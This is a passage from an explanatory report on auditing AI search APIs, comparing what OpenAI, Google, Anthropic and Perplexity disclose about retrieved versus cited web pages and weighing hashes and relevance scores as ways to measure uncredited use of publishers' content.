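| Logged pages | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Measured gap | 0 | 0 |
| True gap | 0 | 10 |

An outside auditor sees only the middle three rows, which are the same for both tools. In set notation, let R be the consumed pages, C the cited pages and L the logged pages. The backslash means "without", so R \ C is the set of pages that the model consumed but did not cite, and vertical bars count the pages in a set:

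true gap = |R \ C|

measured gap = |L \ C|

If every logged page was a consumed page, then:

true gap = measured gap + |R \ (L ∪ C)|

The last term counts pages that the model read but that appear in neither the log nor the answer. It is zero for one tool and ten for the other, but the disclosed data give no way to tell the tools apart. The true gap may therefore be larger than the measured one. It may also be smaller if the log contains results that the model never read.

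Ungrounded citations, which point to pages missing from the log, are little help in estimating how many pages a model read but did not credit. Suppose seven of 100 citations are ungrounded. If the model read every page it cited, the log omits at least seven pages that it read. But the answers credited those seven, so they add nothing to the true gap. The log could also omit any number of uncredited pages, or none. If the model remembered the seven addresses from training, the citations do not prove that the log omitted anything.

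If the log loses pages at random and 7% of cited pages are missing, then about 7% of uncited pages should be missing too, and GPT-4o's expected gap would rise only from 0.18 to 0.19. The gap could be much larger only if the log omits uncited pages far more often than cited ones. The 7% figure can't show whether it does, because it covers only cited pages.

The donated chat histories show that ungrounded citations, meaning those missing from the search results, are a poor guide to how many search results go uncited. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the share of citations that were ungrounded fell from 7.3% to 0.1%, while the share of search results left uncited rose from 82.5% to 92.2%.

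The histories suggest how much might be hidden. If GPT-4o had also cited 17.5% of its results in the API, an answer with two citations would have come from about 11 results, leaving nine uncited, compared with Sonar's median gap of five. Fuller logs could therefore have moved GPT-4o from the best score in the audit to the worst. This calculation does not estimate GPT-4o's true gap, because ChatGPT and the API differ and the model may not have read every result.

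### The reward for disclosing less

If a tool reads twelve pages and cites two, its provider can eliminate the measured gap by adding ten links to the answer or by deleting the ten uncited pages from the log. Deleting them is easier and leaves the product unchanged, but publishers gain nothing from it.

The score can also rank providers in the wrong order. The invented tool with the filtered log cites fewer pages than Sonar and leaves twice as many uncredited. It would still score zero to Sonar's five, making Perplexity look worse because it disclosed more.

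There is no evidence that OpenAI designed its API to do well on this measure, and Search Arena collected the answers before Strauss and colleagues published it. Companies would have a stronger incentive to design for the score if regulators or large customers started to use it. Strauss and colleagues expect Google to be particularly reluctant to disclose full logs, because evidence of how much content it uses could help publishers demand higher fees. They think a smaller company such as Perplexity might use openness to attract customers and content partners.

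Some customers do want fuller logs. In the forum thread *How Can I Log or Display Exact URLs Accessed by Retrieval Tools*, an app developer wanted OpenAI's API to return the exact addresses visited on each request. Another user replied that developers did not have that much control and suggested connecting the model to a separate search service, whose requests the developer could record. OpenAI later added a "sources" field to a different API. Auditors can also weaken the incentive by reporting the gap as unknown rather than zero whenever a log cannot contain uncited pages.

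### Which omissions are defensible

Removing uncited pages that reached the model's context is the hardest omission to defend in a retrieval log, because the attribution gap is a count of those pages. Showing readers a list of cited pages is still reasonable, as long as nobody presents it as a list of everything the model read.

Providers have a better case for removing irrelevant search results, since a log of consumed pages should leave out results whose text never reached the model's context. But the provider needs to state that rule, and it should not assume that uncited results are irrelevant. Amani and colleagues used language models to compare the claims in answers with the text of web pages. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had no support in any cited page but had support in an uncited search result. The model may have known some of those facts already,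 so this doesn't prove that it relied on the uncited pages, but it does mean a provider can't safely discard them as irrelevant.

When a whole search is missing from the log, the auditor loses both the query and its results, and an answer based on the web can look as if it came from the model's training. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation says that the record of a search will "usually (but not always)" include its queries. A missing record may be excusable if a technical fault caused it, but the log should then mark the gap so that an auditor does not assume the model answered without searching.

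Licensed feeds raise a different problem, because a tool may get sports results or share prices directly from a supplier, with no public web page to list. The provider can reasonably keep the contract's price and terms private, and perhaps the supplied text too. Leaving out the supplier's name is much harder to justify, especially if the supplier's payment depends on how often the tool uses its data.

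### Does filtering make audits impossible?

When the filtered log is the only record available, auditors can't measure the attribution gap, because no statistical method can recover pages that left no trace in it. They can still count the links in an answer and check whether the linked pages support it, as Seo and colleagues did for hundreds of thousands of citations. The audit team has since argued that selective disclosure makes independent auditing of attribution practices "effectively impossible", which is true of the attribution gap in this case but too strong as a claim about auditing in general.

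Auditors can also look for a fuller record elsewhere. Amani and colleagues obtained chat histories from 310 ChatGPT users, who requested their own data under European data protection law and donated it. The histories listed an average of 28.4 search results and 4.0 cited pages per response across all the ChatGPT models in the data. This let the researchers measure how often GPT-4o left search results uncited in ChatGPT, which Strauss and colleagues could not do for the API.

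OpenAI produced the donated histories, so the researchers had to trust that the lists of results were complete. The lists also do not show which results reached the model's context. Outsiders can catch some omissions without the provider's help, but it remains unknown how many pages GPT-4o read but did not credit in its API answers from spring 2025.

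## What the OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity search APIs disclose

An auditor repeating the 2025 study today would again send questions to each provider's API and store the responses. OpenAI's API can now return a list of sources that extends well beyond the cited pages, while Google's newest API lists only the cited pages. The table compares each company's main search interface: OpenAI's Responses API, Google's Interactions API, Anthropic's Messages API and Perplexity's Sonar. The Perplexity column relies mostly on other companies' descriptions because Perplexity's guide to its programming library does not define the lists that Sonar returns.

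| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | 26 November 2026 | 17 October 2026 | 28 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 for the company's guide; the other descriptions are undated |
| Search queries | Usually | Yes | Yes, unless the developer leaves them out | Only how many there were |
| Retrieved addresses | Yes, on request | Only cited pages | Yes, unless the developer leaves them out | Yes, but perhaps not all |
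| Pages opened | Yes, for reasoning models | No | No separate record in the search tool | No |
| Page text | No | No | Encrypted, with up to 150 readable characters per citation | A short extract per result |
| Relevance scores | No | No | No | No |
| Hashes | No | No | No | No |
| Links from sentences to sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Numbers in the text |

"No" means that the documentation describes no such field for ordinary web pages.

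### OpenAI's list of sources

A response from OpenAI's API contains an item for each action the search tool takes and another for the answer, which includes the URL, title and position of every citation. Developers get the full list of pages only if they request the "sources" field, which adds a list of URLs to each search.

OpenAI calls its list of web addresses the "complete list", but its documentation describes the addresses both as retrieved and as consulted. The list could therefore show the pages the search returned, the pages placed in the model's context, or the pages remaining at some step in between.

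One small test suggests that auditors can't use the length of OpenAI's source list to judge how much text the model received. OpenAI lets developers choose whether the model receives a low, medium or high amount of search material. In *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, the independent tester rhyannonjoy counted 12 sources at every setting. The test doesn't prove that the list includes unread pages, because the model may have received longer extracts from the same 12 pages at the higher settings.

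The unclear definition has already caused trouble for a developer who used the list to check whether a filter worked. In the forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, the developer reported that websites they had told OpenAI's tool to exclude sometimes appeared in the sources. The block failed if the list shows what the model consulted, but if it shows raw search results, OpenAI may have removed the blocked pages before the model saw them.

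Another developer reported in *Web_search_call returns wrong query when multiple searches are performed* that a response listed pages about Romanian value-added tax under the wrong query. An auditor who wants to know which query led to a page should therefore check that the two at least concern the same subject.

Some entries in OpenAI's source list are real-time data feeds rather than pages. OpenAI labels them "oai-sports", "oai-weather" and "oai-finance", which gives the type of data but not the supplier. A company that sells sports results can't tell from the label whether OpenAI used its data or a competitor's. In a sample response from the thread *Multiple issues using `web_search_preview` with gpt-5* (2025), the answer gives a baseball score and cites a sports feed, but the query field is empty and there is no source list. The developer may not have requested the list, but the response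 should normally have included the query.

For reasoning models, the record of opened pages is better evidence of reading than the source list, though the tool could still open a page and pass none of its text to the model. *Input Items*, in OpenAI's technical reference, also lists an optional field for search results, separate from the sources. OpenAI's guide explains that field only for image searches, so an auditor can't rely on it to contain the text of web pages.

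OpenAI still supports the older Chat Completions API, which Search Arena used for GPT-4o. This API lists only the pages cited in the answer, and Agent Ecosystem Testing found that it does not disclose the search queries.

OpenAI also states that models on the Chat Completions route always search the web before answering, whereas on the Responses API the model decides whether to search. If that was already true in spring 2025, GPT-4o searched the web even for the answers with an empty log, but cited nothing in them.

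### When OpenAI added the list

OpenAI probably added the source list to its API between late August and mid-October 2025, months after Search Arena had collected the answers for the 2025 audit. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the launch of web search in the API on 11 March 2025 but has no entry for the "sources" field. In the forum thread *New search tool?*, developers noticed a new version of the tool whose name included the date 26 August 2025, and one complained that the company had not updated the changelog. By 12 October, a developer on OpenAI's forum was asking why some cited addresses were missing from the source list.

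The field most likely first appeared with the August version of the tool, but it now works with the older version too, so the two may not have been released together. Because OpenAI changed the tool without recording it in its changelog, researchers who compare answers over time need to save the documentation along with the data. Otherwise they could mistake a longer log for a change in how much the model searches.

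### Google's queries without results

Google has moved developers towards its Interactions API, which discloses less about uncited pages than the API it replaces. By 23 June 2026, Google was describing the Interactions API as generally available and recommending it for the latest features and models, according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

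Google's sample response to the Euro 2024 question contains a summary of the model's reasoning, one search query, a widget and an answer that cites two pages. The widget, which is web code that displays suggested Google searches for the user to click, is the only thing in the part of the response labelled as the search result. The pages that the search returned appear only if the answer cites them.

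The measured attribution gap is therefore zero by construction, as it probably was for GPT-4o in 2025, so an auditor should record the gap as unknown.

The older API, which Google still documented in June 2026, kept the list of sources separate from the links between sources and sentences. In principle, a page could be listed without being linked to any sentence, and an auditor could count such pages. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, the technical reference for this record, is unclear about whether this happens. It says the record contains "the retrieved sources" but defines each listed source as evidence that supports a claim in the answer. That definition would limit the list to pages the answer relied on.

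Google has also stopped supplying a number that would have helped auditors. For Gemini 2.0 and earlier models, each link between a sentence and a page carried a score from 0 to 1 for how confident the system was that the page supported the sentence. Researchers could have used low scores to find doubtful citations. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the field is empty. (This was not a relevance score of the kind used to rank pages, since it concerned the finished sentence and not the query.)

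The same format can include the text of a source, but Google supplies text only when the model searches a customer's own documents or another connected data source. For web pages, Google gives the address, title and domain.

The new Interactions API makes sources easier to identify, because its example gives the page's own address. The older API gave addresses on a Google server that redirected to the source, with only the website's name as a title, so an auditor had to follow each link to find out which page it was.

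### What Google lets developers store and analyse

Google also limits by contract how developers may use the data it returns. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March 2026, let developers keep answers for much longer than before but still forbid them to analyse the answers. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service 2025* preserves the version of 20 May 2025.

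| | May 2025 terms | March 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping answer text to improve how an app displays it | 30 days | Two years |
| Keeping answer text in a user's chat history | Six months | Two years |
| Links in the stored text | Excluded | No longer expressly excluded |
| Analysing answers or learning from them | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Collecting links automatically | Forbidden | Forbidden |

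Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, from April 2024, had the same 30-day and six-month periods as the 2025 limits and also excluded web addresses from storage.

Under the 2026 terms, a developer may keep an answer for two years only for the two purposes in the table, and the first covers only answers the app displayed. A developer may also hold an answer temporarily to send it back to Google for improvement, or for the minimum time needed to comply with the law. Users may save individual answers, as long as nobody collects them automatically or turns them into a database.

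The removal of the words "excluding Links" is harder to interpret. Google defines links as something an answer may contain, so a developer can probably now keep the links in a stored answer. But automatically extracting those links into a list would still breach the terms.

An attribution audit collects thousands of cited addresses by program and analyses them, which Google's terms prohibit, with no exception for research. The terms also allow a developer to show an answer only to the user who asked the question, so they appear to rule out publishing a dataset like Search Arena's from an ordinary account. Nguyen and colleagues published an analysis of Gemini API answers in 2026, which suggests that Google permits or tolerates some of this work, but a researcher without written permission would still be taking a risk.

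Google commits to storing the question, any supporting information and the output of a grounded answer for 30 days. A developer's lawful copy could outlast the one Google keeps under this clause, so an investigator who needs Google's record may have to request it quickly.

Google Cloud customers have a separate contract, and Google Cloud listed two relevant changes to it in 2026. In February, the company reduced what it logs for grounded answers and clarified how long it keeps the data. In April, it expanded the rights to copy and store answers from Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for workplaces. This change covers only the version used through a visual interface, so an auditor who uses the API gets no extra rights from it.

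### Anthropic's encrypted results

Anthropic returns much more than Google, but most of it is unreadable. Each search result has an address, a title, the date the site was last updated, and the retrieved text in encrypted form. When Anthropic's model Claude cites a result, the response also includes up to 150 readable characters of the cited text, or roughly one sentence. That may be enough to check a date of birth, but not whether the answer left out an important qualification in the next paragraph.

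To continue a conversation, the developer sends the encrypted text back to Anthropic, whose API decrypts it and restores the search results to Claude's context. The API rejects the request if the encrypted text is missing or altered.

An auditor who saved the encrypted text would therefore have a copy of what the search returned. Anthropic could check that nobody had altered it, which would give the copy some of the integrity an audit needs. But only Anthropic can decrypt it, and the company's guide doesn't describe a way to do so for a publisher or regulator.

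The auditor could also send the results back and ask Claude to quote them. The quotes would be weaker evidence than the text itself, because a model can misquote what is in its context.

Anthropic's search API returns an empty list when a search finds nothing and an error code when a search fails. An auditor can therefore tell a technical fault from a lack of relevant pages.

The developer may hold the only record. Anthropic offers some customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their data after responding. This can cover basic web search but not dynamic filtering.

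### How dynamic filtering makes the list too long

In the newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write a program to filter search results, a feature that is on by default for models that support it. The program requests the results itself, and only its output enters Claude's context.

The API response still lists the results that the program received, each marked with the program run that requested it. In the heat-pump example, it could list all 40 pages even though text from only six reached Claude's context. An auditor who assumed that Claude had read every listed page would count 37 pages as read but not cited, when the correct number is three.

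A log that lists more sources makes the gap look too large, which is the opposite of the error in GPT-4o's 2025 logs. The 2025 scoring method would rank Anthropic below Google even if their tools behaved identically.

The response also includes the program's results, where an auditor should look for the text that Claude received. Anthropic's guide does not specify whether outsiders can read it.

A simpler option for an auditor who controls the request is a setting that makes Claude call the search directly, without the filtering program. Anthropic then loads every search result into the context, so if the tool works as Anthropic describes, the list of retrieved pages is also the list of pages the model read. None of the other three companies documents an equivalent. However, filtering is the default, so the auditor may be testing a configuration that many products built on Claude don't use.

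Since the 18 March 2026 version of the tool, developers have also been able to leave filtered search results out of the response, and therefore out of their own records. Anthropic intends this for automated workflows that don't need the raw search content. The tool returns both queries and results by default, but this setting removes both. For such a response, the 2025 method would record an empty log and a gap of zero, and would discard every citation as ungrounded.

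Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running Claude on longer tasks, has web search on by default but without citations. An auditor of such an agent might see searches but no citations, even if the same model cites its sources through the Messages API.

### Perplexity's two lists

Perplexity's Sonar returns two lists with its answers, "citations" and "search_results". The guide that Perplexity (2026) publishes with its Python library shows how to send Sonar a question but doesn't explain either list. According to *post perplexity sonar*, documentation from the Sonar reseller AIsa, "citations" contains only web addresses, and "search_results" adds a title, a short extract, a date and a source label for each address.

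An auditor probably can't find uncredited pages by subtracting Perplexity's "citations" list from its "search_results" list, although the names suggest this would work. A client library documented on cljdoc treats the "search_results" entries as fuller versions of the citations and uses "citations" only when "search_results" is missing. If its programmers understood Perplexity correctly, both lists describe the same pages, and subtracting one from the other would leave nothing, even if the answer credited only a few of those pages.

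Perplexity credits sources in the text of the answer, using numbers that refer to the listed sources. In the 2025 audit, Sonar typically cited about half of its logged pages, so the list at that time included pages that the answer didn't cite. It's still unclear whether the list contains everything the search returned or only the pages that Perplexity passed to the model. The extracts are useful because anyone can read them, but the model may have received more or less text than they contain.

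Perplexity also sells search results without a generated answer, through a separate Search API. TanStack's *Perplexity Search* describes it as a way for developers to supply ranked web results to another company's model. In the software company DataRobot's integration, each result has a web address, a title, an extract and up to two dates, but no relevance score.

A developer who connects this service to a model can record exactly which text enters the context, because the developer's own program puts it there. That log could be complete, but it would cover the developer's tool, not Sonar, which runs its own searches.

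### What the bill can reveal

Auditors can partly check the logs against usage records. For Gemini 3 and newer models, Google charges $14 per 1,000 search queries after a free monthly allowance. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and reports the number of searches in each response. The client library on cljdoc reads a search query count from Perplexity's responses when Perplexity includes one.

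If a response lists three queries but the bill shows five, the log has omitted two. Agreement between the two records proves little because the provider produces both. But to avoid a mismatch, a provider that hid searches from the log would also have to leave them off the bill and lose the revenue. Small mismatches can have innocent causes, since Google does not count empty queries and Anthropic does not charge for failed searches.

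An auditor can also use Anthropic's bills to estimate roughly how much text Claude read, because the company charges for search results as input tokens, the small units of text the model receives. Anthropic's sample answer about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon used 6,039 input tokens, far more than a short question would need. An auditor could ask the same question with the search tool switched off and subtract that token count from the total. The difference would include the tool's own instructions, and text from early searches can be counted again when Claude searches further, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than to a measurement. It would not show which pages the text came from.

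### Why an API audit may not describe the app

All of these records come from services for developers. Google's terms restrict the Gemini API to professional or business purposes, "not for consumer use". Most people who search with AI use a finished product such as ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode, which may use a different model from the provider's API, or the same model with different instructions and search settings.

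An auditor using an API has to choose many of these settings. OpenAI's options include which websites to search, whether to use live pages and how much material the model receives. Anthropic lets developers encourage Claude to search more readily or to answer from memory. If an audit found that Claude searched the web on 60% of questions, that figure would partly reflect the auditor's instructions.

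The available comparisons suggest that it matters whether researchers test the API or the consumer product. In the mental health study by Nguyen and colleagues, API answers lacked citations more than twice as often as answers from consumer products. The models differed too, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the API itself. To isolate the API's effect, researchers would have to put the same questions to the same model through the API and the app at about the same time, and the providers would have to disclose which model the app was using.

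A third company's software may also drop the sources between the API and the user. LangChain, a widely used library for building AI applications, used to discard Perplexity's `search_results` before they reached the developer. A contributor fixed this in LangChain's *feat(perplexity): expose `search_results` in chat model*. On Pickaxe, a platform for building AI tools, a user complained in *Display Perplexity Sonar citations in responses* that people saw reference numbers without sources, although Perplexity had sent the sources with every answer. A publisher investigating missing credit in such an app could easily blame Perplexity for Pickaxe's omission.

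To make claims about ChatGPT or AI Mode, auditors need to collect answers from those products, as Jiang et al. and Amani et al. did for ChatGPT. An API audit can support claims about the API if the auditor reports the model, the tool version and the settings. If a publisher's page is missing from every list an API returns, ChatGPT may still have read it when answering a user.

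## The proposal to log a document hash and a relevance score

Strauss and colleagues propose that providers adopt a common format for retrieval logs. Every document a tool retrieves would have a stable identifier, typically a hash of its web address, and a relevance score. The tool would pass both from the search step to the final API response. If all providers used the same field names (the proposed names are "llm.retrieval.ids" and "llm.retrieval.scores"), outsiders could compare how many documents each tool reads with how many it cites.

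A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a longer text. The same text always gives the same hash, two different texts almost never share one, and nobody can recover the text from its hash. The proposal aims to use these properties to let outsiders verify a provider's sources without revealing copyrighted material. The relevance score is the number a search system uses to rank a page for a query.

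### Three checks on the heat-pump answer

This is part of a log for the question about heating a house at minus 20 degrees. The scores and hashes are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Identifier | Relevance score | Text reached the context | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| a40b | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| f356 | 0.90 | No | No |
| 19d8 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
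| e27f | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| 5b63 | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| c90a | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| 33 other pages | 0.50 or less | No | No |

The auditor lists the pages the model read by taking the six identifiers attached to text in the context. The auditor then hashes the three links in the answer and looks for the results in the log. They match 7c1e, 19d8 and 5b63, so the model read three pages that it did not cite. One of those uncited pages, a40b, had a higher relevance score than two of the three cited pages.

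The auditor still doesn't know what a40b is, but a newspaper could check whether it is one of its articles by hashing their addresses. If its report on a heat pump field test hashes to a40b, the newspaper has evidence that the model read the report without crediting it. Whether the report deserved a link is a matter of judgement. If 19d8 is the university study that the newspaper was reporting on, the answer arguably credited the better source.

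These checks need the context column, which is not one of the two proposed fields. According to the proposal, the identifier and score would let anyone list every page the model saw, but this holds only if the provider also attaches identifiers to the text it gives the model. With the search results alone, an auditor would take f356 for a highly relevant page that the model had read but not credited. In this example, the website refused the tool's request, so the model never saw the page's text.

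### OpenTelemetry's retrieval span

Strauss and colleagues argue that the software for such logs already exists, and they name OpenTelemetry as one example. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, the data a running system records about its own operation. Engineers mostly use it to find out why a service is slow or failing. A trace records one request as a set of linked spans. Each span records one step, with its timing and a set of named fields. The project also publishes "semantic conventions", agreed names for the fields, so that software from different companies can interpret the same record.

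The span for retrieval is newer than the proposal. OpenTelemetry added it in version 1.40 of the conventions, according to the release history in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, and Datadog's *OTel News* (2026) dates that version to February 2026. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the conventions could record a search from query to citation, developers still had to invent their own field names for the retrieved pages, and other companies' software might not have recognised them.

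OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the new span as a request to a service that retrieves information from a vector database or search system. The "gen_ai.retrieval.documents" field lists the results, and OpenTelemetry recommends that each entry contain at least an "id" and a "score". This is close to what Strauss and colleagues proposed but gives an auditor much less certainty.

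A retrieval span records the list of documents and the query text only if the developer turns them on. Its only required field is the name of the operation, so a valid span can show that a search took place without showing what it found. An auditor who sees no documents can't tell whether the search returned nothing or the developer left the option off. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns engineers on its blog that an empty dashboard can similarly mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

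The "id" doesn't have to be a hash either. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the reference list of fields, defines it only as a unique identifier and gives "doc_123" as an example. A row number from the provider's database would meet that definition, but a publisher couldn't tell which number belongs to its article. The list also has no field for citations and no operation for re-ranking results, although Strauss and colleagues want a trace to cover both.

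The field "gen_ai.input.messages" would be better evidence of what the model read. It holds the chat history given to the model, in the order it was sent, and can include tool results. If an application adds web pages to the chat as tool results, the field records the passages in the context. Developers have to switch this field on too, and recording software may let them shorten or filter it. OpenTelemetry warns that it is likely to contain personal data. Greptime reports that, for sensitive material, the conventions recommend storing the full text separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference to it in the span. A provider could keep passages this way for an authorised auditor without publishing them.

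### An unfinished standard

The OpenTelemetry project reached the highest maturity level of its host organisation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, in May 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Its conventions for generative AI, however, still have the status "Development", so names and structures may still change, and Greptime found no public timetable for making them stable.

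The conventions have also moved to a separate repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May 2026. Version 1.42 of the main conventions, released in June, replaced them with stubs pointing there. The June issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explains that the group working on AI can now make changes without waiting for the main release. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. A regulator or customer requiring the format would therefore have to name a particular draft.

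Software described as following the conventions doesn't always follow them. Zach Groves, an engineer at Datadog, tested several tools that record AI activity and reports that OpenInference was described as compatible with OpenTelemetry but did not use its AI field names. Groves also reports that OpenLLMetry mixed newer names with older and custom ones. Some teams believed they were sending data in a recent format when they were not. This problem may shrink. Datadog describes a new OpenTelemetry component that translates the field names of both tools, and Arize, the company behind OpenInference, has offered to donate its recording code to OpenTelemetry.

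Engineers also often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is enough to find a slow step and may be enough to estimate how often a tool reads a publisher's pages. But a publisher disputing a particular answer may find that nobody kept the trace for that answer.

### Why an application cannot log a provider's search

The retrieval span describes a request that an application sends to a search system. A developer who runs the search can record every result, and Strauss and colleagues note that this takes one line of code in LangChain. But when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Perplexity runs the search on its own servers during a single API call, the developer's software can time the call and save the response, but can't record results that the provider leaves out.

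For Google's newest API, even a correctly formatted OpenTelemetry log would contain only the cited pages from the search. The developer could hash those pages' addresses but would have no relevance scores to record. Only the provider can add the missing pages, by recording spans inside its own systems and returning them with the answer. OpenTelemetry can make these disclosures easier to compare, but the provider still decides what they include.

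### Hashing the address or the text

Strauss and colleagues allow the identifier to be a hash of either the original web address or the file. Only the file hash identifies an exact version of a text, because the address hash identifies just a location on the web.

Changing a single character in a document completely changes its content hash. If a newspaper corrects a spelling mistake after the tool reads an article, the hash of the corrected article will not match the log. Hashes of the raw file would match even less often, because many pages contain advertisements, timestamps or session codes that change on every visit. A provider could strip these out and hash only the main text, but a publisher would need to strip them out in exactly the same way to get the same hash. The standard would therefore have to specify the method in detail, including how to treat spaces and line breaks.

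The hash of a page's address doesn't change when the page is edited, but small differences in the address cause a similar problem. A tracking code, a missing "www" or an extra slash gives an unrelated hash. The provider can clean up addresses before hashing them, but as the 2025 audit showed with YouTube, removing everything after the question mark can merge different pages. An auditor can spot this mistake and apply a better rule only if the log contains the plain addresses rather than hashes.

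The same article can also appear at several addresses. Suppose the tool read the newspaper's heat-pump report on a partner website that had republished it. The newspaper would hash its own address and find no match in the log. A hash of the content would probably not match either, because the partner is likely to have changed the headline or added a credit line.

Near-duplicate fingerprints are an alternative that gives similar texts similar values. One common method divides each text into overlapping runs of words, here three at a time, and compares the runs:

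similarity = number of different runs found in both texts / number of different runs found in either text

The sentences "the heat pump works at minus 20 degrees" and "the heat pump works at minus 25 degrees" each contain six three-word runs. They share four of these runs and have eight distinct runs between them, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. A small edit lowers the similarity much less in a long text. Changing one word in the middle of a 1,000-word article affects only three of its 998 runs, which leaves a similarity of about 0.99 if no run repeats.

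The provider can use MinHash to avoid publishing the runs themselves. It hashes every run in a text and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two texts have the same smallest result equals their similarity. The provider repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions, and the share of results that match estimates the similarity. For two texts with a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.04.

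| What happened to the page | Hash of the address | Hash of the text | Near-duplicate fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher corrected one figure | Match | No match | Probable match |
| Another site republished it with a new headline | No match | No match | Probable match |
| The publisher replaced the whole text | Match | No match | No match |
| A link to it gained a tracking code | Match only after clean-up | Match | Match |

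An auditor can use fingerprints to find copies and edited versions, but not to tell which version the model read. In the heat-pump example, whether the answer is right could depend on the difference between minus 20 and minus 25, which would barely change a fingerprint of the full article. When several newspapers publish the same agency report, the auditor also needs the address to determine who deserves credit.

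For public web pages, a plain address would be more useful than a hashed one. OpenAI already returns addresses on request, and an address reveals little or none of a page's copyrighted text. A content hash would add evidence of which version the model received. If a court later orders the provider to produce the text it gave the model, anyone can hash that text and compare the result with the log. This works only if nobody has altered the log in the meantime, which the hash does not prove. If the model received only part of a page, the provider should hash that part separately, because a hash of the whole page can't show which part the model read.

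### What hashes reveal about users

Hashing keeps an address secret only if outsiders don't know it and can't guess it, as with a private document behind a long random link. The newspaper in the example found its article by hashing addresses it already knew, and anyone else can do the same. An ordinary computer can hash millions of addresses a second, and lists of public web pages are easy to obtain. Someone with a large enough list could turn most of a published log back into readable addresses.

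Readable addresses can expose what a user asked. If one answer drew on a page about a rare cancer, a page about a trial drug and the contact page of a clinic in a small town, the question is fairly easy to guess even if the log leaves it out. OpenTelemetry warns that the query text field may contain sensitive information but gives no such warning for the list of documents. Even with the user's name removed, several answers from the same conversation may together identify the person.

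Near-duplicate fingerprints are no safer. They are designed to match similar texts, so an observer can recognise a page without an exact copy of it.

A keyed hash prevents this kind of guessing by including a secret key in the calculation:

identifier = H(key, address)

Without the key, an observer who suspects that a user read a particular page can't compute the page's identifier and look for it in the log. Publishers can't either, so the protection removes the main benefit of the hash. An auditor could still count the identifiers in the log, but couldn't match them to the links in the answer unless the provider marked which ones were cited.

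Someone trusted therefore has to hold the key. If the provider holds it and answers publishers' enquiries, publishers have to believe the provider when it reports no match. An independent body could hold the key instead, but it would be able to work out what users had read and would need strict rules. A provider could also agree a separate key with each publisher and use it only for that publisher's pages, so that each publisher could find only its own articles. But the provider would then have to manage keys for a huge number of websites, and researchers couldn't use the logs to compare tools across the whole web.

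If the key never changes, a page has the same identifier in every answer, so observers can see which identifiers are most common and guess that they belong to very popular pages. Using a new key for every answer prevents this, but outsiders can then no longer count how often a page appears. Strauss and colleagues want publishers to have that count so that payments can be automated.

Keyed hashes are worth the added effort mainly for logs of real conversations, because a log of an auditor's own test questions can include unhashed document addresses without exposing any user.

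### Why relevance scores are hard to compare

OpenTelemetry defines the score as "the relevance score of the document". It does not specify a scale or require the log to record the scoring method. Search systems use several methods, often one after another, and scores from different methods are not interchangeable.

A keyword system rewards pages that contain the words of the query, especially rare ones. In BM25, a widely used formula, each query word adds:

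rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × page length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, and k and b are settings the operator chooses. With k at 1.2 and a page of average length, a word with a rarity of 4 adds 4 points if it appears once and about 6.3 if it appears three times. The system adds up the points for all the words, so longer queries tend to give higher scores and there is no fixed maximum. Rarity also depends on the collection of pages, so two companies can give the same page different scores for the same query.

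A vector system converts the query and the page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It usually scores the page by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a value from −1 to 1. A re-ranking model processes the query and a passage together and estimates how well they match. Some of these models produce scores between 0 and 1, and others produce scores with no fixed limits.

The methods can also rank the same pages differently. Suppose a re-ranking model produced the scores in the heat-pump log, and the tool had also computed keyword and vector scores for three of the pages.

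| Page (scores invented) | Keyword | Vector | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e, cited | 12.7 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| a40b, not cited | 21.4 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 5b63, cited | 15.0 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The tool cited the best of the three pages according to the re-ranking score, but according to either of the other scores it cited the worst and left out the best. A provider that could choose which score to disclose might choose the one that made its citations look most sensible.

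When a tool sends several queries, it may merge the results with a formula based on each page's position in the lists. One common formula adds 1/(60 + position) to a page's score for each list in which it appears. A page that comes first in all three lists for the heat-pump question would score 3/61, or about 0.05. This is the highest possible score, but an auditor used to cosine scores could easily think the page was irrelevant.

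Ranks are easier to compare than raw scores, and Strauss and colleagues would accept a rank in place of a score. An auditor could then check how often each tool fails to cite its top-ranked page. The provider would still have to state which list the rank comes from and whether the tool ranked whole pages or passages. A page that the model reached by following a link might have no rank or score.

### Why a high score does not show use

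A search system computes the relevance score before the model answers, so the score can only measure how well a page matches the query. The proposal incorrectly describes it as a measure of how relevant the page was to the answer. In the heat-pump log, page f356 has a score of 0.90, but the model never read it. The model did read a40b, but may have taken nothing from it because 19d8 contained the same facts. Page c90a has the lowest score of the six pages in the context, but it could be the only one that mentions a faulty thermostat setting the answer relies on.

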